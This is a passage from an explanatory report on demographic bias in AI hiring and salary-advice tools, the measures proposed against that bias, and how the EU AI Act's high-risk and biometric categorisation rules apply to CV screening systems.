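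The form of the question therefore affects the size of a gap. A model can give two applicants almost the same score out of 100, but it has to favour one when asked to choose between them. This may partly explain why Rozado found a preference for women across professions, while the models in *Automating inequality?* scored women lower in male-dominated ones. The models, cues and CVs also differed, so the two studies can't show which factor was responsible.

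A broader explanation is that two stages of training can push a model in opposite directions. Pretraining teaches it that most truck drivers are men, and post-training teaches it not to disadvantage women or minorities. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that it greatly increased the advantages for women and Black candidates. The result of a particular test would then depend on which stage's influence the prompt triggers more strongly. A name on a CV that clearly signals gender or race may trigger what the model learned in post-training, while a word like "supportive" may trigger only the older association from pretraining.

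This account fits much of the evidence but doesn't predict individual results well. It would not have predicted that GPT 5.4 alone would reverse direction on pay when the cue was a name, or that a culture description would create a gap. The logistics company therefore can't rely on published results in place of testing its own assistant. Most of these studies concern US names and gender or the categories Black and white, so they are even weaker evidence of how a model would treat a West African applicant for an accounting job in Germany.

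### Real applicants

All the experiments above use invented or altered applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what happened to 4.2 million real ones, submitted by about 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used screening software from one vendor, pymetrics.

This software did not use language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The software recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41.8% of applications scored below that.

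Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths benchmark, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no problem at this level. Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately, as US guidelines require. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and the share varied by type of job.

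| Type of job | Positions with enough data | Share with adverse impact against Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 25.0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 16.7% |
| Management | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 13.9% |
| Sales | 64 | 3.1% |
| All positions, including other types | 772 | 10.6% |

Of all applications by Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions with adverse impact against them. Stanford HAI's research summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes this figure as a share of applicants, but 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. According to the summary, equal recommendation rates would have advanced 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants.

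The records can't show whether the system treated equally suitable applicants differently, because nobody tested the same applicant under two identities. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers did not test whether the games predict success at work. Still, the data show that a system can produce unequal outcomes without names, CVs or any obvious demographic cue, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

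The study is indirect evidence about language models, and it doesn't measure how often a chatbot disadvantages Black applicants. But its method applies to any screening tool, and it confirms on real decisions the experimental finding in *Automating inequality?* that an acceptable average can hide gaps in particular jobs.

The study also suggests that employers who share a supplier may reject the same people. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Many recruitment products rely on the same few language models, so one model's bias could likewise affect an applicant at many employers. The effect may be weaker with language models, because the products give them different instructions and the same model can rank a CV differently from one run to the next.

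### Advice to users, and developers' own tests

Bias can also affect people who ask a chatbot for help. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested advice on salary negotiations. A user who is given a lower figure may ask for less. Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026) attributes the work to researchers at Harvard and MIT. In the first experiment, prompts stated the person's gender, and men received higher recommendations in all six combinations of occupation and age, by an average of $2,408.

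The second experiment used only names and put 20,000 questions to each of four models. All four recommended more for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 to $15,915. The researchers therefore stress the consistent direction and the results for each model instead of an overall average. The smallest effect was 0.14 standard deviations, too small for a single user to notice.

Other evidence here also suggests that names have a smaller effect. In one check by Keita and colleagues, changing only the name and pronouns led to a salary difference of $63 in men's favour (confidence interval from $563 in women's favour to $729 in men's). When they kept the name but replaced descriptions associated with women with ones associated with men, the recommended salary rose by $589. Such wording can also affect replies to users. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports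 Johns Hopkins University research in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women.

In October 2024 OpenAI published a study of whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when it knows the user's name. The company used a language model to compare many answers and found no difference in overall quality between users whose names suggest different genders or ethnic groups. Where the answers did differ, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. OpenAI has since replaced the models in that study, but the 2026 experiments by Tonneau and colleagues, which included GPT-5.2, also found that most gaps linked to users' names were close to zero.

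These reassuring results are compatible with the salary findings. The user's gender matters little to most chatbot requests, such as those for a recipe or a piece of code, so the average difference across all requests can be tiny even when salary advice differs by thousands of dollars. Tests of users' names also don't cover the people whom users assess. For example, the recruiter's name could have no effect on the CV assistant even if Mr Diallo's name lowered his rank.

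### Removing names

Completely deleting the name removes any bias that depends only on the name. Two otherwise identical CVs become the same document, so any remaining differences in their results are random. This is a cheap first measure for the logistics company, and if it repeated its paired test, the gap would almost necessarily be zero.

That zero would be misleading if other details still signalled the group. The classifier in *Automating inequality?* identified gender 81% of the time without names or pronouns. Researchers at the University of Melbourne likewise argue in Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* that blinding CVs may work for human recruiters but not for AI, which picks up much subtler signals. Removing names would also not eliminate the $589 difference that Keita and colleagues measured, since both versions had the same name. The company would have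 to vary schools, languages and affiliations in CVs without names to find out how much bias remained.

Removing names can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a model favours women or Black applicants when it sees their names, hiding the names removes that advantage but leaves any disadvantage from the wording of their CVs. Selection rates could then become less equal, though people who think the advantage was unfair may still consider the change an improvement.

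### Anti-bias instructions

Adding an instruction to the prompt is even easier than deleting names, and many companies rely on this, according to SMC España. In *Automating inequality?*, asking the model to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling it to favour women raised their scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, over seven times the 2.7% gap in male-dominated jobs. That instruction would also have increased women's existing advantage in jobs such as nursing.

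Antipov reports that the CVs a model wrote for men and women became more alike when the prompt gave details of the applicant's education and experience. This helped more than telling the model to be neutral, but the bias in judging the CVs persisted.

Karvonen and Marks found that simple anti-bias instructions worked in simplified tests but failed once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer. This helps explain why such instructions can look more effective than they are. A software firm that checked its instruction on a one-line job description could honestly report success and still sell a biased product. A fair test runs the instruction in the complete prompt that customers will use.

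### Further training

Post-training has large effects, but it doesn't necessarily make the treatment of different groups more equal. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it increased the advantage for women by 325%, to 4.25 times its earlier size, and the advantage for Black candidates by 330%. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 171%. Post-training increased the weight models gave to skills and experience too, but more for women and Black candidates than for others.

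The training in this comparison was general-purpose and did not specifically target equal scores for matched CVs. A developer could train for this directly by giving a model the same CV under different names and penalising differences in its scores. Such training might work well for the names and jobs in the examples but leave or worsen bias elsewhere. In the Llama model that Sun and colleagues studied, for example, post-training reduced explicit bias but increased bias in word associations. The logistics company, as a customer, has little influence over training, but it can ask for the results of matched tests before and after training, including results for groups that the developer did not have in mind.

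### Edits to internal representations

Karvonen and Marks obtained the best measured result by changing the model's activations while it read an application. They first found a direction *u*, of length 1, that separates texts about different groups. They then replaced each applicant's position along that direction with the same neutral value. If *h* is the activation and *m* is the midpoint between the groups' averages, the edited activation is:

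$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (m \cdot u)\,u$$

The first subtraction removes the activation's component along the direction, and the last term adds the neutral amount. The rest of the activation, including most of the information about qualifications, stays the same. The edit reduced gaps of up to 12 percentage points to less than 2.5 in every case, and usually to less than 1, with little loss of general ability. The researchers found the directions using simple artificial examples, but the edit also worked in realistic hiring prompts and against subtler cues such as colleges.

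The method needs access to the model's weights, so the logistics company and any software firm that rents a closed model cannot use it. It also works only for groups whose direction someone has looked for, so an edit for race and gender may leave bias by age or disability untouched. It may not work on other tasks either. In *Fair on the Surface?*, a similar edit backfired on recommendations. An edit therefore needs the same paired tests as an instruction, on the task people will use the model for.

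### Human review

Having a person make the final decision is a safeguard only if that person sees the rejected applications. The positions in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average, which Bommasani and colleagues consider too many for anyone to read. With fewer applicants, people sometimes overrule a ranking. The researchers cite earlier work in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time.

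Reviewers may also adopt the bias they are supposed to catch. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and other researchers tested this with 528 people, who chose between applicants of different races after seeing recommendations from a simulated AI. People chose white and other applicants at similar rates when the recommendations were unbiased, but followed strongly biased recommendations up to about 90% of the time.

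AI's influence on people can help when the human is the more biased of the two. In a field experiment on recruitment, Avery found that human evaluators on their own rated women lower than men, and that showing them each applicant's AI score closed the gap. The AI tool would have needed a substantial bias against women to produce a less diverse result than recruitment without it. The tool may not have been a language model, and the experiment did not test whether people can correct AI.

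Human review would probably work better if the recruiter judged some applications before seeing their ranks and regularly read a random sample from the bottom of the list. In the invented case, the recruiter reads the top 40 CVs, so she would still see Mr Diallo's at nineteenth. If an applicant's name moved their CV from 35th to 50th, the recruiter would read it only if it was in the random sample.

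## Deciding whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act

Whether the assistant is a high-risk AI system depends on what the software firm intends it to do, whatever gap, if any, the logistics company's paired test finds between the two names. The firm has to settle this question before it sells the assistant.

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out the test for whether a system is high-risk. The most detailed guidance on it is the draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the guidance was due by 2 February and that the consultation on the draft was to run until 23 June. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it was then still collecting comments on a template for one of the duties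 that come with high-risk status. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

### Five questions in order

A provider can classify a system by answering five questions:

1. Is the product an AI system?
2. Does the Act ban the use?
3. Does the intended purpose fall under Annex III?
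4. If it does, does one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Does the system profile people, which would rule the exemption out?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A product built on a language model easily meets this definition. A spreadsheet formula that rejects everyone with less than three years' experience probably doesn't, because a person wrote the whole rule. The formula could still discriminate, but the AI Act would not cover it.

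The Act's nine bans include emotion recognition in workplaces, so a tool that infers applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews would probably be banned. A system that only reads the text of CVs is unlikely to fall under any of the bans. If a ban does apply, nobody may sell or use the system for that purpose, and the other questions no longer matter.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It names particular uses within each area, and the European Commission stresses that the list is closed. A system that ranks applicants for a private flat is therefore not covered, even if it greatly affects their lives, unless it also does something on the list, such as scoring their credit. The Commission must review the list every year and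 can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess.

None of the five questions is about whether a system's outputs are biased. The potential for discrimination matters only in borderline cases, when deciding whether a system falls within a listed use. For example, the Commission would class as high-risk a system that targets job advertisements without profiling anyone, if the system could lead to a risk of discrimination. That judgement is about what such a system might do in recruitment. A bad result in a bias test cannot add an unlisted use to the list.

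### How far recruitment extends

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The European Commission says they are included because recruitment is the main way into the labour market and because employers have much more power and information than applicants.

The Commission interprets recruitment broadly, as lasting from an employer's search for potential applicants until the contract. The high-risk category therefore covers software that searches professional networks for candidates or decides which users of a social network see a vacancy. An advertisement that appears on an accounting website because of the site's subject is outside the category, since anyone who visits the site can see it. Selection also covers self-employed people, so a platform that ranks freelancers for consumers who need a job done is high-risk.

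Evaluating candidates means making any assessment of their suitability, merit or potential. The assessment doesn't have to determine who gets the job. According to the Commission, it only has to be one that "appreciably influences the decision-making process", for example by producing a shortlist or putting some applicants first. The assistant's ranking clearly does this if the recruiter reads only the top 40 of 200 CVs.

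The recruiter's power to overrule the ranking does not affect whether the assistant is high-risk, because it does not change what the assistant is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a provider cannot use it to avoid that status. This seems sensible, since reviewers often follow biased recommendations instead of correcting them. Human involvement can matter for the exemptions, but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

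A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a product into parts. Suppose the software firm sold one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the job advertisement and a third that sorts the results. Each module might look harmless, but the Commission would judge them as one system if their joint output materially influenced decisions about applicants. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A module can still qualify for an exemption if it is separable and its output does not feed into the assessment.

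### Intended purpose and paragraph 12

The intended purpose is much harder to identify for a chatbot, which can draft a poem, correct a spreadsheet or rank 200 accountants, than for a product that does one thing. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft addresses products like chatbots, and may be the draft's most important paragraph for companies that sell them.

Under paragraph 12, an authority would look at everything the provider says about the product, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", which makes the system high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies in particular where the high-risk use is feasible and reasonably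 foreseeable given what the system can do. Ranking CVs is a feasible and reasonably foreseeable use of any current chatbot.

A provider can avoid having its system classed as high-risk by excluding high-risk uses, but one sentence in the terms of service may not be enough. Suppose a chatbot company's terms forbid using the product for hiring decisions, but its website shows a manager asking the chatbot to compare three applicants. The Commission would disregard the exclusion because the website promotes the forbidden use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the company's materials. The company would have a much better case if its website, help pages and sales presentations all said that customers must not use the chatbot to assess job applicants.

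The hardest case is a company that advertises its chatbot for "any task at work" but never mentions hiring. Paragraph 12 suggests that this omission counts against the company. The company could reasonably object that Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider", and a use that nobody mentions is not obviously specified. The Act also has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside the intended purpose. Paragraph 12 treats foreseeability as evidence of purpose, which makes the two harder to distinguish.

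The Commission could reply that advertising a product for every task amounts to specifying every task, and that a use the company never ruled out is hardly misuse. This reply is convincing for the chatbot advertised for "any task at work". It is weaker for a chatbot whose materials describe a few uses, such as translation and coding, and don't mention others. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

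According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft significantly broadens the practical scope of the high-risk rules. Paragraph 12 alone could do this, because a single listed use would make a whole general-purpose chatbot high-risk. A company that wanted to avoid this would have good reason to exclude recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all its materials. Users could still paste CVs into the chatbot, but the exclusions would affect who is responsible when they do.

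### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed purpose can still avoid high-risk status if its task is minor. It needs to meet the conditions of only one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3). The licence checker, audit tool and CV database below are examples from the European Commission's draft.

| Exemption | A recruitment tool that could qualify | A change that would probably disqualify it |
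|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register | It also scores applicants on their qualifications |
| Improving completed human work | Corrects the wording of an assessment that a recruiter has finished | It proposes a different assessment |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looks for bias or inconsistencies in anonymised records of past hiring | It proposes outcomes for current applicants |
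| Preparatory task | Organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database | It labels some CVs as more useful than others |

The provider does not have to show separately that its system poses little risk, but the Commission wants authorities to interpret the exemptions narrowly and in light of their shared rationale that the system should not materially influence the decision. A score or a ranking is therefore not a narrow procedural task. A recommendation about a particular person is not a preparatory task, although a list of the relevant laws for an official to consult could be.

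The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before selling the system, it must write down the intended purpose, which exemption it relies on and why, and why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database, and the Commission encourages customers to check the entry. An authority can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

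*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, kept this registration duty but shortened the entry, so providers no longer have to summarise their reasons. The logistics company could therefore find out which exemption a supplier relies on, but would have to ask the supplier why. Registration applies only to systems with a listed purpose, so a provider that decides its product is not a recruitment system at all has nothing to register. This makes that conclusion more attractive than an exemption and harder for outsiders to check.

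### When a system profiles people

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, however minor its task. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. According to the European Commission, processing is profiling only if it is automated, uses personal data, and is meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

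AI systems always meet the condition of automated processing, and a CV with a name and a work history is personal data. Whether a recruitment tool is profiling applicants therefore usually depends on whether it evaluates them. Evaluation involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, for instance about someone's reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions from the result. A tool that files CVs by the applicants' degrees is probably not profiling them, but one that predicts who will be a good accountant is.

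Implicit categorisation makes the definition of profiling harder to apply. A language model that only reformats CVs may still form an internal representation of each applicant's likely gender, which researchers could detect with a probe. If that alone counted as profiling, almost any tool that used a language model on CVs could lose its exemption. The words "objective" and "evaluate" suggest a narrower reading, in which an unintended representation that plays no part in an assessment is not profiling. If the representation did affect an assessment of the applicant, the system would already be evaluating people.

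A tool that checks for discrimination can also lose its exemption if it profiles people. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. It is not exempt because it profiles the recruiters. The audit tool in the table keeps its exemption partly because it uses anonymised records. If the logistics company used a language model to guess past applicants' origins from their names, the company would need personal data, and the exemption would be harder to defend.

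### When a user becomes the provider

The provider has most of the duties for a high-risk system, so a company that only uses one will want to avoid becoming its provider. Under Article 25(1), the logistics company would become the provider of the ranking assistant if it put its own name or trademark on the assistant, although a contract could allocate the duties differently. It would also become the provider if it made a substantial modification, perhaps by retraining the assistant to imitate the company's own past hiring decisions. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, in a way that makes it high-risk.

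The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it normally has to help its successor. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. They also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The logistics company would need this help because it could not otherwise learn much about a chatbot whose developer keeps the weights private.

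The duty to help does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company that excludes recruitment therefore keeps its product out of the high-risk category and owes no documents to a customer that ignores the exclusion. That customer would then have the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. In practice, this may mean that the customer cannot lawfully use the chatbot to rank applicants, which is presumably the exclusion's purpose.

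### Five versions of the CV case

Small changes to the invented case lead to different classifications, even if the same language model produces every answer.

| Version | Likely classification | Likely provider |
|---|---|---|
| A plain chatbot | Depends on whether its materials consistently exclude high-risk uses | The chatbot company |
| A chatbot marketed to recruiters for assessing applicants | High-risk | The chatbot company |
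| A CV formatter | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it | The software firm |
| A CV ranker | High-risk | The software firm |
| A recruiter who ranks CVs with a chatbot against its terms | Uncertain, but probably high-risk | Probably the logistics company |

A plain chatbot can remain outside the high-risk category even if many recruiters secretly use it, provided its provider has properly excluded use in recruitment. The EU's AI Office would usually supervise the chatbot if the provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities would normally supervise the software firm's assistant, which uses someone else's model.

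Whether a chatbot marketed to recruiters is high-risk depends more on the task it is advertised for than on its audience. Assessing applicants is clearly high-risk, but writing job descriptions may not be. The European Commission would exempt a tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills into a job description, but not one that works out the required skills itself. The second kind of tool could introduce bias, because a model that learned from past vacancies could add a requirement that fewer women meet, which might exclude women before they apply.

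The CV formatter puts every application in the same layout, so recruiters can find the degree and work history in the same place. The Commission's draft exempts a very similar tool, although it calls the task "narrow procedural" while citing the provision on preparatory tasks. The exemption is less secure for a language model than for older software, because a language model may rewrite the text as well as move it. If it shortened Mr Diallo's work history or changed "led a team" to "supported a team", it could influence the decision. The software firm should therefore check that the formatter copies facts accurately, and test it with different names.

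The formatter would also lose its exemption if its output fed a ranker. For search tools, the Commission exempts a database of CVs that recruiters can search, but classes a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, finds matching profiles and produces a shortlist. Even if two search boxes look the same to the recruiter, one that lists every CV containing the words "tax law" is close to the exempt database, while one that interprets the request "find me the best tax accountants" and returns ten names is close to the high-risk tool.

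The ranker is the easiest version to classify. It is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, which is a listed use, and none of the exemptions fits. Even if one did, the ranker would lose it because it predicts how suitable each applicant is.

The hardest case is the recruiter who ignores a chatbot's terms. On one reading, the logistics company changes the chatbot's purpose by using it to rank applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1). This reading stops a company from avoiding every high-risk duty by breaking a contract. On the other reading, the provider's documents define the purpose, so a customer who disregards them has misused the system without changing its purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should help.

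The company's conduct would probably matter. If it told staff to rank applicants with the chatbot, saved a standard prompt for doing so and used the results for every vacancy, it would be hard to deny that it had given the chatbot a new purpose. The case for that conclusion is weaker if a single recruiter once pasted in ten CVs against company policy. Applicants have the same rights under discrimination law either way.

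Under paragraph 12, if the chatbot company never properly excluded recruitment, the chatbot was already high-risk before the logistics company used it for CVs. The chatbot company would therefore remain the provider, and the logistics company would only be a deployer. Oddly, this means a company that wants to rank applicants with a general chatbot could have fewer duties if its supplier's terms are vague. Relying on this would be unwise, because the Court of Justice might reject the Commission's interpretation and leave the company with a provider's duties.

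### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for the product-safety route from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council set these dates in the AI Omnibus of 8 July 2026. The Annex III rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

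The high-risk rules take effect later for systems already on the market. If the software firm lawfully sells its first copy of the ranker before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply only once the firm significantly changes the ranker's design. Selling more copies of the same type and model to new customers after that date won't trigger them. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

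This exception could last for years for software that rarely changes. It is less useful for a product built on a language model, because suppliers often replace the model. Whether a new model counts as a significant change of design is debatable, but there are good reasons to think it does. The results of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that replacing one model with another could reverse the direction of a ranker's bias even if the interface stayed the same.

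The classification already matters, even though the rules have been postponed until 2027. A company that signs a three-year contract for a CV ranker in December 2026 will still be using it when they take effect. The company could ask the supplier now how it classifies the product and whether any planned changes would end the exception.

### Is purpose the right test?

Classification by purpose is predictable. The software firm can classify its ranker before anyone has used it, and a customer can largely check the result by reading the manual and the sales pages. If classification depended on biased output, it would vary with who ran the test and how. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues can reveal gaps in opposite directions, so a ranker could be high-risk when tested with names but not when tested with dialect. Its status could also change every time the supplier updated the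 model.

Under the present rules, finding bias doesn't change a system's classification, which also gives companies one less reason to avoid testing for it. If it did, a provider that found bias would face expensive duties that a competitor could avoid by never checking.

Classifying systems by purpose also means that the strictest duties apply to decisions with serious consequences. A biased ranking that keeps someone from getting a job is more serious than a biased answer about who should organise a party. The high-risk rules are still likely to affect far more organisations than the bans or the rules for general-purpose models, according to *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

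One weakness is that the provider writes most of the documents that determine the purpose, and then assesses them itself. Paragraph 12 limits this by requiring consistency, and authorities can reclassify a system, but only if they notice the problem. Uuk reports that the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have a similar complaint about the Act's rules for the most advanced AI models. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

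A more fundamental objection is that small harms from a general chatbot can add up. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the model with the smallest gap between names recommended salaries $1,594 lower for women. Suppose 100,000 women a year asked such a chatbot what salary to request, and one in ten ended up earning that much less. Together they would lose about $16 million a year, possibly far more than applicants would lose through unfair treatment by one company's ranking system. Yet a chatbot that advises people on their own negotiations is not being used to recruit anyone, so the advice would not make it high-risk.

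In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council accept that serious bias also occurs outside the high-risk category. They mention tools that score applications for public permits and licences, whose bias can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services. The Omnibus allows, but does not require, providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk to use sensitive data under strict conditions to look for bias.

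Defenders of the present approach can argue that high-risk status is a poor remedy for diffuse harm because it would apply to the whole chatbot, including its recipes and homework help, when the problem lies in a small share of the answers. Discrimination law and the separate rules for general-purpose models also still apply. This argument is persuasive about the remedy, but the harm may still go unnoticed because people who don't know about a disadvantage are unlikely to complain about it.

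The Commission could cover some of these cases by adding uses to Annex III. Article 7 allows this only within the eight existing areas, and only if the new use poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. Scoring applications for business licences might meet the risk condition, because a refusal can end someone's livelihood. Salary advice would be harder to add, because the harm to each person is small and uncertain even where the total is large.

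## Whether inferring race or gender counts as biometric categorisation

The AI Act's rules on "biometric categorisation", including a ban on inferring race, apply only to inferences from someone's body or physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. A system that reads only text will rarely fall under them, even if it does what most people would call categorising by ethnicity. For example, the CV assistant might rank applicants lower because it infers that they are of West African origin.

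### The definition, the ban and the high-risk category

Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. The categories don't have to be sensitive. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 16*, lists hair colour, tattoos and language alongside religion and sexual orientation. The definition excludes categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and technically necessary for it. This exclusion could cover an online shop's filter that classifies facial features to show customers how a product would look on them.

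Article 5(1)(g) bans the sale and use of biometric categorisation systems that infer an individual's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation, sex life or trade union membership. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* (2025), the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, even to systems already on the market, and authorities have been able to impose penalties since August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover systems that analyse a crowd without singling anyone out. It also does not cover labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of biometric data.

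Point 1(b) of Annex III makes biometric categorisation high-risk if the system infers "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics" and the ban does not apply. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the system must infer a sensitive attribute from biometric data. The Commission counts an attribute as sensitive if Article 9(1) of the GDPR lists it. The ban already covers most of that list, so the Commission considers point 1(b) relevant mainly to ethnic origin, health and genetic data. One of its examples is a system that analyses how patients walk and sorts them by stage of disease.

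The following table applies the Commission's reading to inferences from a face, a voice or other biometric data.

| Inferred attribute | Status under these provisions | Does EU law forbid discrimination on this ground at work? |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Banned | Yes |
| Religion | Banned | Yes |
| Ethnic origin | High-risk | Yes |
| Health | High-risk | Only where it amounts to a disability |
| Gender | Neither banned nor high-risk | Yes |
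| Age | Neither banned nor high-risk | Yes |

The different treatment of race and ethnic origin is hard to defend. The GDPR and the Race Equality Directive both refer to "racial or ethnic origin", but the ban lists only race. Another of the Commission's high-risk examples is an airport camera system that sorts travellers by ethnic origin, inferred from features such as face and gait. If the system's categories were "Black" and "white" instead of, say, "West African" and "Northern European", the ban would presumably apply. The Commission offers no test for distinguishing the two, so a provider might try to escape the ban by renaming its categories. Authorities should look at how a system actually sorts people, whatever it calls the groups. Until a court rules, any company that infers ethnic origin from faces is taking a serious legal risk.

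### What makes data biometric

Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as face shape, fingerprints, voice or typing rhythm. The GDPR's definition also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification, but the AI Act's does not. Typing patterns that suggest a customer's gender but cannot identify her may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

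In the Commission's draft, a system that infers emotions from the way a person types uses biometric data, but one that infers them from the typed text does not, even if it uses stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style.

The Commission describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, and a turn of phrase is none of these. A name is even further from the definition, because it doesn't come from measuring the body. One objection is that choosing words is also behaviour, and that stylometry can sometimes identify an author. The Commission's example also doesn't fully settle how to treat written dialect, because it is about the tone of an article, not the author's ethnic group.

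### Gender and age

Assigning people a gender or an age from biometric data is biometric categorisation, since Recital 16 mentions both. But Article 9(1) of the GDPR lists neither, so the Commission places such systems outside point 1(b). It gives the example of a system that assigns customers a gender from their keystrokes to personalise advertising. For the same reason, point 1(b) does not cover age checks for betting sites or tobacco machines, or a border camera that estimates travellers' age and gender. The camera could still be high-risk under the migration heading if its purpose is to assess the risk that travellers pose.

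The Act's wording also allows a wider reading, in which "protected" attributes include those protected by discrimination law, such as sex and age. Point 1(b), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*, covers "sensitive or protected" attributes, and "protected" would add little to "sensitive" if it referred only to the GDPR's list. The Commission relies on Recital 54, which, in the copy published by DATUREX, refers to attributes "protected under Article 9(1)" of the GDPR. A recital can help interpret a law but cannot override it, so the Court of Justice could still disagree with the Commission. The Commission's reading has a practical advantage, because the wider one could make a simple age check at a vending machine high-risk.

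Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission treats remote biometric identification as high-risk partly because biometric systems can discriminate by gender and age. The keystroke system could cause the same kind of harm. If it showed advertisements for management jobs mainly to customers it classified as men, it could be high-risk as a recruitment system, though not as a biometric one. If it offered women worse prices, it could lead to unlawful sex discrimination without being high-risk.

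### A name, an accent, a photo and a dialect

If a recruiter asks a text chatbot where Mamadou Diallo's family probably comes from and it answers "West Africa", the chatbot has inferred ethnic origin from a name. This is not biometric categorisation, because a name is not biometric data. The system's purpose makes no difference here, so even a program built to predict race from names, such as pyethnicity, is outside all three provisions.

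This gap is large because models can often guess race or ethnicity from names quite accurately. A face is harder to change than a name, which may justify stricter rules for faces, but a job applicant usually has to give a name. A tool that guesses applicants' origins could still be high-risk because of its role in recruitment, and its written guesses are sensitive data under the GDPR.

Whether a voice assistant performs biometric categorisation depends partly on its design. Some assistants convert speech into text and pass only the words to a language model, so the model never receives the accent. Others let the model process the audio directly. A recording alone may not be biometric data, because the definition requires specific technical processing. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator gives the example of software that analyses a recording for qualities such as tone,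 pitch and inflection (Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the ICO's draft guidance on biometric data*). A model that detects an accent in audio does something similar.

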